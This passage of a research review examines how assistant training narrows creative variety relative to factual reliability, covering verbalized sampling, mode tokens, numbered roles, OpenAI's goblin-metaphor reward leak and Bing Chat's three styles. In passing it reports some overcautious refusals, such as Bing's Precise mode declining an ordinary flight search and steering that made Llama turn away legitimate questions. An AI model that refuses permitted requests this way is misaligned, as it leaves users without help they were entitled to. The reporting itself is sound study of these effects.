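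Skobelev and colleagues make the same point with people as the standard. They divide the probability that two of a model's answers match by the probability that two people's answers match. A score of 1 means the model is as varied as people, and a score of 2 means it has half as many effective choices. Before extra fine-tuning on human answers, three of their four models scored between 1.6 and 2.9 on opinion surveys. On programming problems, where they measured how similar two programs were instead of requiring an exact match, both Qwen models were more varied than human programmers and both Gemma models were less varied. The fine-tuning moved scores towards 1, whether they had started above or below it.

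The result has a mathematical basis. The gap between the two matching probabilities can't exceed the square root of the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model's, so a divergence of 0.01 allows a gap of at most 0.1. A model that learns the human distribution well must therefore learn its variety too. Training on a little data can widen the gap at first, as it did for the one model that started close to the human level on surveys. The result shows that fine-tuning doesn't always narrow the range of a model's answers. But none of this work involved preference training, and matching the spread of human answers is a different goal from writing something original.

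Developers' choices after pretraining can also make a large difference in models that people use. According to Parikh, two releases of DeepSeek's V3 share the same original pretraining. The March 2025 release gave eight identical answers in 35 of the 96 categories, and V3.2 did so in 7.

On balance, assistant training usually narrows creative output. Preference training is one of several causes, and in some models a minor one. Replacing the preference data would not undo any narrowing that came from the example answers or the base model.

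### Whether work against hallucination reduces creativity

If creativity and hallucination are the same thing, any method that reduces hallucination should also make a model less creative. Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025) expected roughly that in *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*. They tested three such methods, all of which work while a model is answering and don't change its weights.

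*Chain of Verification* has the model draft an answer, write questions that would test it, answer those questions, and then revise the draft.

*Decoding by Contrasting Layers*, or DoLa, changes how a language model picks each token. The model passes text through a stack of layers, and even an early layer can yield a provisional prediction. DoLa subtracts the early layer's scores from the final layer's. This raises the ranking of tokens whose scores grew in the later layers, on the theory that factual knowledge tends to enter there.

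*Retrieval-augmented generation* searches a collection of documents and adds the most relevant passages to the prompt. In this study, the collection consisted of programming tutorials, documentation and code, and the prompt included the top three passages.

The researchers used two benchmarks. NeoCoder has 199 programming problems, each with about 30 human solutions, and bans up to five techniques per problem so that the model has to find a less usual solution. Its score for divergent creativity is the average share of a program's techniques that appear in none of the human solutions. If a program uses five techniques and one is new, it scores 20%. In CS4, a model revises a story to meet between 7 and 39 requirements. The diversity score is the product of the shares of two-, three- and four-word sequences that are unique. Both benchmarks also score convergent creativity, meaning success at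 the task within the rules.

The table gives changes in divergent creativity relative to the same model without the method, so a 5% gain on a score of 20 would bring it to 21.

| Method | NeoCoder (programs) | CS4 (stories) |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of Verification | Up to +12.5% for Llama 1B; +2% to +4% for Llama 8B and Qwen-Coder 7B; −3% to +2% for Mistral 7B | About +5% to +8% for two Llama models; about +2% for Mistral 7B |
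| DoLa | Mostly between −2.5% and −0.5% | About −8% for Llama 1B; −3% to −2% for the others |
| Retrieval | Between −5% and +3%, with no clear direction | Not tested |

Convergent creativity hardly changed. One method raised the creativity scores and another lowered them, so the results don't support a general rule that less hallucination means less creativity.

Banerjee and colleagues suggest that self-questioning leads the model to consider more possibilities. A simpler explanation is that Chain of Verification gives the model a second draft, and a second draft without checking might have helped as much. They have more evidence for their explanation of DoLa. They trained simple classifiers to predict from each layer's activity whether a program would be creative, and the early layers, which DoLa subtracts, predicted it best. When they strengthened the most predictive layers and weakened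 the least predictive ones, divergent creativity rose and convergent creativity did not fall.

Retrieval may have had little effect because the passages were a poor match for the programming problems. The problems were presented within short stories, and the documents were tutorials. A search that found unfamiliar methods might have helped.

The design limits what we can conclude about assistants. Neither benchmark measures hallucination, so we can't compare how much creativity a method loses with how much factual accuracy it gains on the same answers. NeoCoder's divergent score counts a strange technique as new even if the program doesn't work. CS4's score depends on how much wording is repeated, and the Olmo stories showed that variety of wording and variety of ideas can move in opposite directions. Many of the changes are also only a few per cent.

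Above all, the experiment changed how models answer, not how developers train them. An operator could switch DoLa off for a poem and on for a question about Lisbon, but training against hallucination changes the weights used for every request. Comparing a model's stories before and after factuality training such as F-DPO would be a more direct check.

### Whether rewards on one kind of prompt change behaviour on another

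Rewarding a model only for correct answers to factual questions may also change the metaphors it writes. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built a model in which such a side effect is as large as possible.

They put one of two labels, "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B", in front of each of a set of easy multiple-choice science questions. The questions under the two labels were identical. They then wrote transcripts for two characters. Alice answers correctly when the label is A and refuses when it is B, and Bob does the opposite. Each reply begins with the character's name. They fine-tuned a small model, Gemma 3 1B, on 1,500 of these transcripts, half from each character. Afterwards the model answered as Alice about half the time and as Bob the other half, whatever the label.

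Reinforcement learning then trained the model on A questions only, with a reward for each correct answer. Accuracy on A rose from 0.40 to 0.63, and accuracy on B fell from 0.40 to zero. The model had learned to be Alice, who refuses under label B. It had not forgotten any science, because the questions were the same under both labels. Rewarding correct answers to B questions instead turned the model into Bob, and it refused on A.

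A little algebra explains the result. Treat the model as a mixture of fixed policies:

π(y | x) = w_Alice · π_Alice(y | x) + w_Bob · π_Bob(y | x)

Training can change only the weights w, which add up to one. If each character gets 60% of questions right under its own label and none under the other, a model with equal weights scores 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 under both labels. On A questions, Alice's answers earn an average reward of 0.6 and Bob's earn nothing, so training moves weight to Alice. When her weight reaches one, accuracy is 0.60 on A and zero on B. In a preliminary run that sampled answers at a temperature of 1, Barzdukas and colleagues saw accuracy on A rise from 0.30 to 0.60. Accuracy in the main experiment started at 0.40 because the model was tested at temperature zero, which exaggerates small imbalances between the characters.

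The effect also appeared in variations of the same experiment that used three other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, or replaced the labels with two different kinds of question. The researchers also built a model with six labels and twenty characters, each of whom answered under three labels and refused under the other three. Rewarding answers under labels A, D and F selected the one character who answered under all three. Accuracy was then about 60% on those labels and zero on B, C and E.

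Something similar could happen with facts and fiction. A model might have a careful manner and an inventive one, and tend to use the same one for every kind of request. Rewarding factual accuracy would then select the careful manner. The model would write plain metaphors, even though training had never penalized a metaphor and it could still write better ones.

The experiment proves that this can happen but doesn't measure how often it does. The researchers built in the link between the two labels. No character in the fine-tuning data answered under both, so the model could not be rewarded for answering under A without becoming a character who refused under B. The researchers call the result an existence proof and describe the setup as deliberately simple and artificial. It remains an open question whether care with facts and dull metaphors are linked in an ordinary assistant.

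A third character, Carol, answers correctly under both labels. When training uses only A questions, Carol and Alice earn the same reward, and whichever of them started with more weight ends up with more weight. When training uses a mix of A and B questions, Carol earns twice as much reward as Alice or Bob, and training selects her. A developer who wants both kinds of answer therefore has a reason to reward answers to both kinds of prompt in the same training run, even if accuracy is the main concern.

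A little evidence comes from more natural training. Karouzos and colleagues also examined six versions of Olmo 3 7B that had gone straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, with rewards for mathematics, code, following instructions or a general mix. These models' stories were about as varied as the base model's, and an AI judge preferred them over the base model's about half the time, as expected if nothing had changed. Rewards for other tasks seem not to have affected the stories. But this is a weak test, because training that had so little effect on mathematics can't be expected to change stories much. On school mathematics problems, the best of the six was right 61% of the time, against 56% for the base model.

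### Facts and fiction in the same model

The fullest comparison of both uses in one model also comes from Karouzos and colleagues. Training raised Olmo 3's accuracy on those mathematics problems from 56% in the base model to 93% in the finished Think version and 80% in the finished Instruct version. It also made the model's stories much more alike. Sixteen stories written for one prompt were equivalent to 6.9 distinct stories before training and about 2.6 after. An AI judge preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

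On tasks with checkable answers, some of the lost variety is harmless because it comes from the model making fewer mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues separated this effect from real narrowing by measuring variety among correct answers alone. Real narrowing accounted for less than 10% of the drop on one programming test, 57–64% on mathematics, and 83% on a test of following precise instructions. Stories have no wrong answers to remove, so fewer mistakes can't explain the drop from 6.9 to 2.6.

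Factual knowledge is a different skill from mathematics, and *Stick to What You Know* (2026) tested it in the Instruct line of the same 7-billion-parameter model. After DPO, the model made more claims that the evidence supported, and it also refused more often. Reinforcement learning then raised the share of its claims that were supported. Combined with the figures from Karouzos and colleagues, these results mean that DPO made the model more reliable about facts at the same stage where it lost 23 points of variety.

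That looks like the trade-off Mohsin and colleagues predicted, but the two changes may have separate causes. DPO used about 260,000 comparisons covering many kinds of request, so different comparisons could have produced each change. *Stick to What You Know* also found that factual reliability doesn't depend on the later stages. The researchers fine-tuned the base model on example answers adapted to what it already knew, with no preference training, and the resulting model had a higher share of supported claims than any official checkpoint. It is unknown whether that model's stories are more varied.

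Narrowing can also hurt factual uses. Asking a model the same question many times helps detect guessing only if its answers vary when it is unsure. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, sampled ten answers to each question in TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. All ten answers meant the same thing for 1% of questions with the base version of Qwen3-14B and for 28.5% with the assistant version. On such questions, comparing the samples is no better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. The problem varies widely between models, and the figure for Mistral-7B was only 1%.

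Karouzos and colleagues saw a related failure on the same test, TruthfulQA. Taking the most common of sixteen answers usually improves accuracy, but here it lowered every model's accuracy because the most common answer was often the misconception. A model that had kept more variety in its answers would have been better for both creative writing and fact-checking.

None of these studies tracked both abstention and human ratings of originality throughout one model's training. Karouzos and colleagues evaluated stories with automatic measures and an AI judge, while West and Potts used human judges but tested only the base model and two finished assistants. A better experiment would ask every checkpoint for obscure facts and for metaphors, have readers rate the metaphors without knowing their source, and count how often the model declines a question it would have got wrong. It would also need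 to repeat the training with different proportions of factual and creative prompts. Otherwise, it couldn't show whether a fall in originality after DPO came from the factual comparisons, the creative ones or DPO itself.

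## Steering one model with system prompts and mode tokens

An operator who has only a finished assistant can't undo its training, but can change the text the model reads before it answers. This is the cheapest of the three remedies. An app for poets can add "be inventive" to its system prompt, and a reference service can add "answer only if you are sure". The mixture that described Alice and Bob helps here too, with manners of answering in place of characters and proportions that depend on the prompt:

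π(y | x) = Σₖ w(k | x) · π(y | x, k)

Here k is a manner, such as plain or playful, and w(k | x) is the probability that the model adopts it for prompt x. An instruction becomes part of x, so it can shift the weights w. Suppose a model asked for a metaphor about time uses a stock manner in 95% of its responses and a fresher one in 5%. Adding "Be inventive" to the prompt might change that to 40% and 60%. If training has removed the fresher manner altogether, the instruction can't bring it back, and the model may just add adjectives to a stock metaphor, such as time as a river.

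Raising the temperature flattens a model's output probabilities for factual questions as well as creative requests, so it can't be used to vary only the creative answers. Jain and colleagues gave 344 requests to five models and collected five answers to each request at several temperatures. When they raised GPT-4o's temperature from 0 to 2, the average number of meaningfully different answers to a creative request rose from 1.18 to 1.89. Answers to questions with one correct answer varied more at both temperatures, and their average rose from 1.57 to 2.38. Most of these questions were obscure ones that GPT-4o often gets wrong, so it had many guesses to spread across, but at most one of the different answers to each question could be right.

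### Saying what kind of difference is wanted

In Jain and colleagues' own method, the model first sorts the request into one of their eight categories, then receives an instruction that names the kind of difference wanted in that category. The instruction for creative writing is to use a new tone, genre, point of view, theme or structure. For a question with one correct answer, the answer must stay the same and only the wording may change.

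They tried this in two ways, either requesting all five answers in a single reply or requesting one answer and then sending follow-ups for more. The table compares GPT-4o's results using these follow-ups with its results from ordinary sampling and from a general follow-up request for "a different response". The figures are the average number of different answers out of five, as counted by three AI judges.

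| Kind of request | Temperature 1, no follow-up | General follow-up | Follow-up that names the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | 2.11 | 2.19 | 1.06 |
| Problem with a verifiable solution | 1.27 | 1.24 | 1.31 |
| Open-ended problem or design | 1.30 | 1.84 | 2.82 |
| Encyclopedia inquiry | 1.13 | 1.35 | 1.74 |
| Creative writing | 1.40 | 2.44 | 3.31 |
| Advice or opinion | 1.19 | 2.84 | 3.20 |

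Specifying the kind of difference wanted increased variety in every open-ended category and nearly eliminated it where only one answer was right. Claude 4 Sonnet gained even more on creative requests, giving 4.62 different answers compared with 2.98 with the general follow-up. When asked for a metaphor involving time, the models usually compared it to a river, but the more specific instruction produced other images.

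The figure of 1.06 for factual questions is weak evidence that the model knows the answers, because the instruction tells it to keep its answer and it can see what it said before. If its first guess at the winner of the Rosenblatt Award is wrong, it will repeat the wrong name five times. An operator who wants to use repetition as a test of knowledge still has to ask in separate conversations, without the instruction. Jain and colleagues checked accuracy and found that their method often maintained it and sometimes improved it.

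They also conclude that the extra variety barely reduces quality. This is fair for creative writing with follow-ups, where GPT-4o's average score on a five-point checklist fell from 4.78 to 4.63. When the model gave all five answers in a single reply, its score fell to 4.45 for creative writing, and from 4.41 to 3.39 for encyclopedia questions. One likely reason is that the five answers had to share a limit of 1,024 tokens, which leaves about 150 words for each.

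The method also depends on how accurately the model sorts requests. The three commercial models put 82–86% of requests in the right category, compared with 56% for Llama 3.1 8B and 46% for Mistral 7B. Some of these mistakes are harmless, such as confusing a request for advice with a design problem, since both call for varied answers. Others add variety where only one answer is wanted. With Mistral, the specific follow-up produced more distinct answers to single-answer questions than the general one did (1.57 against 1.15).

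All five answers also came from one conversation, so the experiment doesn't show whether a hundred users who ask separately would get different metaphors.

### Verbalized sampling

Zhang and colleagues, who traced mode collapse to raters' typicality bias, developed a prompt that they tested across separate requests. They call the method verbalized sampling. It works as follows:

1. The operator rewrites the request. "Tell me a joke about coffee" becomes a request for five jokes about coffee, each with its probability.
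2. The model writes the five jokes and puts a number beside each, such as 0.18 or 0.07.
3. The application picks one, either at random or in proportion to the stated probabilities.
4. If it needs more, it sends the request again.

The idea behind it is that a collapsed model gives the most typical response to any request. In the paper's example, a model asked for a coffee joke tells the same one five times out of five. But the most typical set of five jokes contains five different ones. Asking for probabilities as well makes the most typical response something like the spread of jokes in the pretraining data. Rewording a request can therefore produce responses that the direct request no longer does.

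Zhang and colleagues collected thirty answers to each of 100 prompts for poems, stories and jokes, in batches of five. They compared direct requests, plain lists and lists with probabilities. An automatic score from 0 to 100 measured difference in meaning, and people rated pairs of answers from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| | Direct request | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
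| Poems, automatic score | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories, automatic score | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes, automatic score | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |
| Poems, human rating | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories, human rating | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes, human rating | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Verbalized sampling makes creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as direct prompting. On the automatic score, though, asking for a list without probabilities accounts for 59% to 89% of the gain. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) left the method out of its main experiments because it did no better than asking for many answers. When GPT-4o could list up to 100 answers to simple questions, it covered 92.8% of the possibilities without probabilities and 87.2% with them. Llama 8B did slightly better with probabilities. But those questions had many short answers, and human ratings suggest that the probabilities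 matter more for longer writing. People saw almost no difference between stories from direct prompts and stories from plain lists, but a clear difference once the prompt asked for probabilities.

An operator can also adjust how varied the responses are by setting a probability threshold in the prompt, for example by asking for five responses that each have a probability below 0.01. Lowering the threshold made Gemini 2.5 Flash's poems, stories and jokes more varied. Larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity from the method as smaller ones. The basic version lowered quality somewhat, mostly in the smaller models, but a version in which the model reasons before writing avoided that loss in the larger ones.

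Zhang and colleagues tested the method on commonsense reasoning and report that it doesn't reduce factual accuracy. For factual questions, much depends on what the application does with the list. Suppose the model lists five names for the Rosenblatt Award, with the correct one, Michio Sugeno, ranked first at 40%. An application that samples from the list by probability, as it would for jokes, gives the user a wrong name 60% of the time. One that takes the top name gives the right answer, and one that withholds any answer below 50% returns "I don't know". The same prompt can therefore serve both uses, provided that the application can identify which use it is serving and the stated probabilities are reasonably reliable.

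### Where prompts run out

Prompting can't recover everything. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions in the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, at sizes from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each model wrote many stories beginning "Once upon a time", and an AI judge labelled each story's genre, setting, main character's name and five other features. The researchers measured how widely the labels varied.

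Larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, but instruction tuning reversed this. Asking the tuned models to brainstorm first, or to write several different stories in one reply, increased variety, but never to the base model's level. In most cases variety still fell with size, although Llama's stayed about level when it wrote several stories at once. These results are compatible with Zhang and colleagues' finding that larger models benefit more from prompting, because a large model may gain more from a good prompt and still have lost more in training. In one comparison, Zhang and colleagues recovered about two-thirds of the base model's diversity.

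One line in a system prompt is also often too weak to override the manner a model learned in training. *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that is told to play a six-year-old but, when asked for the melting point of iron, answers 1,538 degrees Celsius. It does this because preference training has rewarded it for being helpful, articulate and well informed on almost every request.

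Their remedy strengthens the line without changing the weights. At each step, the model computes its scores for the next token twice, once with the operator's system prompt and once with a default such as "You are a helpful assistant." The difference between the two sets of scores is what the operator's prompt contributes. The method adds more of it:

z = z_operator + α · (z_operator − z_default)

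A model turns the scores z into probabilities, and α sets the strength. At α = 0, the operator's prompt has its usual effect.

Suppose "river" and "lodger" are the only candidates for the next word. The model gives them 90% and 10% under the default prompt, and 70% and 30% under "be inventive". The split becomes 38% to 62% at α = 1, and 14% to 86% at α = 2. If both prompts give Mexico 99% and Argentina 1%, the difference between the prompts is zero and α has no effect on the fact, whereas a sampling temperature of 2 would cut Mexico to 91%. In that respect the method is much better targeted than temperature. But it also amplifies side effects. If "be inventive" lowered Mexico from 99% to 97%, an α of 2 would lower it to 78%. The method also makes the model follow the instruction more strongly without making its answers more even, so "lodger", at 86%, could become a new cliché.

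Dong and colleagues tested five open-weight models with between 7 and 32 billion parameters. At α = 1, strict accuracy at following instructions about format and length rose by an average of 5.2 points, and by 8.5 points for Llama 3.1 8B. The largest changes came where the instruction conflicted with the assistant's usual behavior. When told to play a student who is weak at mathematics, Qwen2.5-14B still solved 91% of school problems. The share fell to 31.5% at α = 1 and 11% at α = 2. When told to write for a given age, the same model missed the target reading level by an average of 3.4 school grades, and at α = 2 the error fell to 1.8.

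Strong settings hurt performance in other tests. Told to play a strong student, Qwen2.5-14B solved 92.5% of the problems at α = 0 and 75.5% at α = 2. When the researchers restricted Llama to one subject, such as medicine, an α of 1 raised its refusals of off-topic questions from 18% to 61% but lowered its acceptance of legitimate ones from 99% to 73%. Replacing the default prompt with an explicit description of the unwanted behaviour worked better. At α = 3, Llama then refused 63% of off-topic questions and accepted 96% of legitimate ones.

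This evidence is indirect for creative work. None of the five benchmarks measures originality, and the researchers set the temperature to zero, so they could not see whether repeated answers became more varied. The method roughly doubles the computation for each answer. It also needs the model's scores for every token, which the developers of closed models may not provide.

### Teaching a model where to be inventive

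A developer can go further and train the model to recognise a switch. *PRISM* (2026) points out that few existing methods let anyone turn diversity on only when it is wanted. Most either add it everywhere or leave it to the prompt. *CREATIVEINSTRUCT* (Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2026) trains an assistant to do the switching itself in the middle of an answer.

The researchers start with 4,000 writing requests. A method called BACo writes three answers to each by switching between a base model and its assistant version as the text is written. The base model supplies words where many continuations are plausible, and the assistant supplies punctuation and the more predictable words. The researchers then put one mode token before each stretch from the base model to mark the start of creativity, and another after it to mark the end. They fine-tune the assistant on these 12,000 tagged answers.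 The fine-tuned assistant works without the base model. It writes the opening token when it is about to loosen its style, and the closing token when it returns to normal.

The table compares stories from five models before and after this training. Difference in meaning is measured with embeddings. For difference in plot, an AI judge reduces each story to a graph of characters and events and estimates how many changes would turn one graph into another. Relevance is an AI judge's score from 1 to 5 for how well a story keeps to the request.

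| Model | Difference in meaning | Difference in plot | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.31 to 0.46 | 0.37 to 0.55 | 3.99 to 3.39 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.29 to 0.40 | 0.44 to 0.52 | 4.26 to 3.84 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.25 to 0.30 | 0.42 to 0.48 | 4.91 to 4.31 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.40 to 0.37 | 0.45 to 0.50 | 3.36 to 3.02 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.25 to 0.30 | 0.47 to 0.48 | 4.76 to 4.01 |

Plots became more varied in all five models, though barely in the last. Names did too. In Llama's stories, the share of proper names that were unique among answers to the same prompt rose from 18% to 37%. But in every model, relevance to the prompt fell by 0.3 to 0.75 points and coherence slipped. A separate reward model for writing quality scored the new stories higher for four of the five models.

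Three people compared sets of five very short stories from Llama before and after the training. They judged the post-training set more creative in 70.3% of comparisons and more diverse in 57.4%, but the diversity result is not significantly different from chance. They agreed so little about quality that the researchers dropped that question.

The tokens affect quality more than variety. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama on the same stories without the tokens, its output scored 0.44 for difference in meaning, nearly as high as with them. But most models wrote less coherent and less relevant stories when trained without the tokens. Marking the loose passages seems to help a model keep the looseness within them.

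Sahu and colleagues also found that training Qwen3 8B to write looser stories did not make it worse at mathematics. Before reinforcement learning on mathematics, the creative version solved 42.4% of problems on the MATH benchmark, against 37.4% for the ordinary assistant. The reinforcement learning added 3.5 points to each. On a set of competition problems called AMC, both versions started at about 43%, and the same training raised the creative version to 47.8% and the ordinary one to 43.8%. Reinforcement learning has more to work with when a model tries more approaches, which would explain the creative version's larger gain on AMC but not its lead on MATH, which existed before that training.

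This approach may work less well for facts. The training data switch to the base model where the next word is uncertain, and that uncertainty may reflect a lack of knowledge, as Mohsin and colleagues pointed out about sampling. In a story about the Lisbon earthquake, a small model may be uncertain about both the invented name of a baker and the year of the disaster. If it has learned to switch to creative writing wherever it is uncertain, it could do so just before giving the date.

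### Numbered roles

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) leaves the switch with the operator. Its method, MODA, adds a line to the system prompt that reads "You are role 1", or any number up to six. The numbers mean nothing at first. During reinforcement learning, all six roles answer the same request, and each earns a reward of this form:

reward = λ_q · q + λ_d · g · d − penalties

The quality reward, q, comes from an ordinary reward model, and d is the distance in meaning between an answer and the most similar answer from any other role. The gate, g, is 1 if the answer is good enough and 0 otherwise. The two λs set the balance, and the penalties discourage tricks such as switching language or writing very long answers.

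Measuring distance to the nearest answer rewards each role for writing something different from the others. If five roles write about rivers and one about a lodger, the five get almost no diversity reward and only the sixth gets much. The gate sets a minimum score to stop a role from being rewarded for nonsense. Before training, the original model answers each request five times, and the threshold is the lowest of those scores plus a fraction of the gap between their average and the highest. "Time is a stapler's Tuesday" is far from every answer about rivers, but should score below the threshold.

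Without a role line, the model answers in its standard way. The paper's example of a request that needs this is one for Albert Einstein's birthday. The paper's title comes from another request, "Name a shade of blue." Asked a hundred times, the trained Qwen3-8B named 40 different shades with its roles switched on, compared with 18 for the original model.

On four tests of scientific ideas and creative writing, MODA raised diversity by 155.5%. It also raised the average score on seven general tests, including TruthfulQA and the knowledge test MMLU, by 10.3 percentage points. These results are good evidence that one set of weights can support both a varied mode and a competent standard mode. They are weaker evidence about factual reliability, because an average over seven tests can hide a lower score on one of them, and none of the seven mainly tests whether a model declines to answer when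 it is unsure.

Roles also help with the hundred separate users. An operator can assign each user a role at random, which gives the model a basis for answering them differently even though it can't see the other conversations. Leaving the roles on for a factual question is risky because training has taught the model to disagree across the six roles. Only the gate discouraged disagreement about facts, and it is only as good as the reward model behind it.

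### Building the control in from the start

MODA and CreativeInstruct add a switch to a model whose range training has already narrowed, whereas Springer and colleagues try to prevent the narrowing. They put a short annotation before each pretraining document, listing details such as its topic, its domain and the people in it, so the model learns to write an annotation before the text. The example answers used in instruction tuning also have annotations, but the model isn't trained to predict them at this stage. It therefore learns how a good assistant phrases a story about a given subject, without learning which few subjects are most common in the example answers.

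Given a new request, the model writes an annotation as a plan and then follows it. A 2.5-billion-parameter model trained this way closed about 85% of the gap in story variety between an ordinary tuned model and a base model, and the method worked better with larger models. Instruction tuning can't correct the annotations, which could be a drawback for factual questions. If the annotation for "What is the largest Spanish-speaking country?" names the countries involved, the base model's wrong guesses stay in the plan.

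*Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the control its own input, separate from the conversation. An ordinary model receives instructions and conversation in the same stream of text and has to infer from all of it which style to adopt. A few sentences that read like a Reddit thread can make it write like Reddit. In this section's notation, whoever writes the most text has the most influence over w(k | x).

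Mancelle-3B has a separate component that reads a list of features the next passage should or shouldn't have, drawn from a vocabulary of 844. The part that generates text can read from this component but can't alter it. Throughout pretraining, the list described the upcoming passage, so the model learned to rely on it. The researchers sometimes spliced unrelated passages together, which made the preceding text a poor guide to what came next and the list more useful.

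Mancelle-3B responded more strongly to its controls than Pythia-2.8B, an open model of similar size, did to prompts or adjustments to its internal activity. It was about as steerable as Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and much more resistant to adversarial text, despite being trained on less than 5% as much data. A smaller version also outperformed a conventional model of the same size trained with the same recipe, which suggests that the advantage comes from the separate channel.

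That robustness would be useful to the novelist who has spent an hour inventing treatises with the assistant and then asks whether one of them exists. With a separate control set to factual, fifty pages of fiction should influence the answer less. Castillo and colleagues tested how well the model holds a requested feature, but not whether it gets facts right or varies its stories. Their method for translating a sentence describing the wanted behaviour into features is also still imprecise, reaching a similarity of 0.41 with the ideal settings, where 1 would be a perfect match. Only a developer willing to pretrain a new model can use either method.

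### Who works the switch

All these methods keep one model, so the assistant that wrote the novelist's scene can also answer questions about it, using the same knowledge and conversation. But something has to decide when to switch modes. A system prompt sets the mode once for a whole application, which works for a poetry app but not for a general assistant. Jain and colleagues' classifier chooses a mode for each request, and gets about one in six wrong even with a good commercial model. Neither can handle a short story with a factual afterword, where the standard changes partway through the answer. CreativeInstruct can switch within an answer, but it learned where to switch from uncertainty, not from whether a sentence is a sincere claim. Training on answers in which people had marked the invented parts would address that more directly.

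How much variety remains in the model's weights is easier to check. An operator can ask for a metaphor about time a hundred times each with and without the instruction, then ask a set of obscure factual questions under both settings. If the instruction leads the model to replace its river metaphors with other images and the factual answers don't change, the prompt is enough. If the model keeps comparing time to a river, rewording the instruction may still help, as verbalized sampling shows. If a request for five unlikely metaphors also produces five rivers, the variety has to come from further training or a different model.

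## Separate models for factual and creative work

A developer can train two model variants with separate weights, one for factual questions and one for creative writing. The main argument for separating them is that training for one use then can't disturb the other. That kind of interference happened in the artificial experiment with Alice and Bob, and something similar occurred by accident, on a smaller scale, in ChatGPT.

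ChatGPT once offered a "Nerdy" personality. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), it combined a system prompt asking for playful language with a training reward for that style. The reward turned out to favour metaphors about creatures. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" tended to score higher than answers to the same problem without them. OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but as mentions of goblins increased with the prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and two-thirds of its mentions of goblins, and the remaining third appeared in responses to users who had not chosen Nerdy.

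A reward meant for one style changed how the model wrote in others. This is good evidence that interference happens in real assistants, but the change was a harmless verbal habit, and OpenAI doesn't report whether the reward affected factual accuracy.

Separate weights might not have prevented the problem. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins in the example answers used to fine-tune GPT-5.5. That model never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. A factual variant trained on a creative variant's answers could pick up habits the same way, so the developer also has to keep their training data separate.

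The timing of the split also matters. In the three models that Parikh followed through training, the range of outputs narrowed mostly during training on example answers, before preference training. A creative model split off after the example-answer stage would start with the same narrow range as the factual one.

### Bing Chat's three styles

In March 2023, Microsoft let users of its mass-market search chatbot, Bing Chat, choose between Creative, Balanced and Precise styles. Asked how they differed, Mikhail Parakhin, the Microsoft executive in charge, listed "differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models, different prompts, etc." (OnMSFT, 2023). So the styles differed in both weights and prompts, but he didn't say in that reply how much each contributed.

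Search Engine Roundtable's *How Bing Thinks About The Bing Chat Modes* (2023) quotes advice on when to use each Bing Chat mode. Creative was for new content and gave longer, more expressive and slower answers. Precise was the most factual and minimized conjecture. Balanced was the fastest and suited common tasks such as search.

Journalists who tried the styles found that they didn't always fit their names. Mok ran the most detailed test, in *Bing's AI chatbot now has three different conversation styles*, giving each style the same five requests. Creative and Precise both wrote a song about tech layoffs in Beyoncé's voice, but Balanced refused on copyright grounds. When asked for flights to Miami, Creative and Balanced gave the wrong dates, and Precise mistook this for a booking request and declined. When asked for dinner ideas, Precise gave correct recipe links, while some of the other styles'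 links were wrong. Mok concluded that all three styles were unreliable.

Gizmodo's *‘Dance, Bing, Dance’* found that the three modes differed mainly in the length of their answers and in how readily they gave opinions. Asked about bears, Precise replied that it had no personal opinions, while the other two called them fascinating. When the reporter asked for an essay on the Gettysburg Address, only Precise wrote one, and Creative offered an outline. The reporter tried only a handful of requests, once each, so the test can't show whether Precise was more accurate on average or Creative more original.

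Microsoft maintained Bing Chat's styles separately for some time. Creative and Precise ran entirely on GPT-4, while Balanced used a mixture of models, according to The Decoder's *Bing Chat offers 100% GPT-4 in creative and precision modes*. Precise received its own large update in September 2023 (Search Engine Roundtable, *Microsoft: Bing Chat Precise Mode Now Better*, 2023).

In Search Engine Roundtable's *Bing Chat / Microsoft Copilot Mode Usage* (2023), Parakhin estimated that 60–70% of users were on Balanced, the default, and about 15% on each of the specialised styles. A selector helps only those who use it, and most factual and creative requests probably went to the compromise setting.

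The selector disappeared in stages during 2024, after Microsoft renamed the product Copilot. In March, Microsoft (2024) told administrators of the business version that a settings toggle would replace it. In May, people using Copilot in the Edge browser complained in *Why does Copilot's conversation style option leave only "more Balanced" ?* (2024) that the other two styles had gone. Business users reported the same in July, including BrittneyRobertson (2024) in *Conversation Styles Missing*.

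A user in the forum thread *Disaapearance of More Precise and More Creative Options* quoted Microsoft's support staff on the reason. According to that quote, the company wanted to spare users the "cognitive overhead of model selection" and have Copilot choose the right model itself. Another user replied that Copilot was choosing the wrong one and that they now got only the creative style. On this account, Microsoft still used different models but had moved the choice from the user to a router, a program that decides which model should handle each request.

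### What assistants offer in late 2026

Some products that look like separate assistants share the same weights. ChatGPT's personalities include Quirky, which OpenAI recommends for brainstorming and creative writing, and Efficient, for people who want direct answers. OpenAI says these personalities change how ChatGPT communicates, but not what it can do or the safety rules it follows. Developers can set similar personalities in a system prompt, according to OpenAI's *Shaping your agent’s personality*. But a preset can also affect the weights if the developer trains the model to follow it, as happened with ChatGPT's Nerdy personality.

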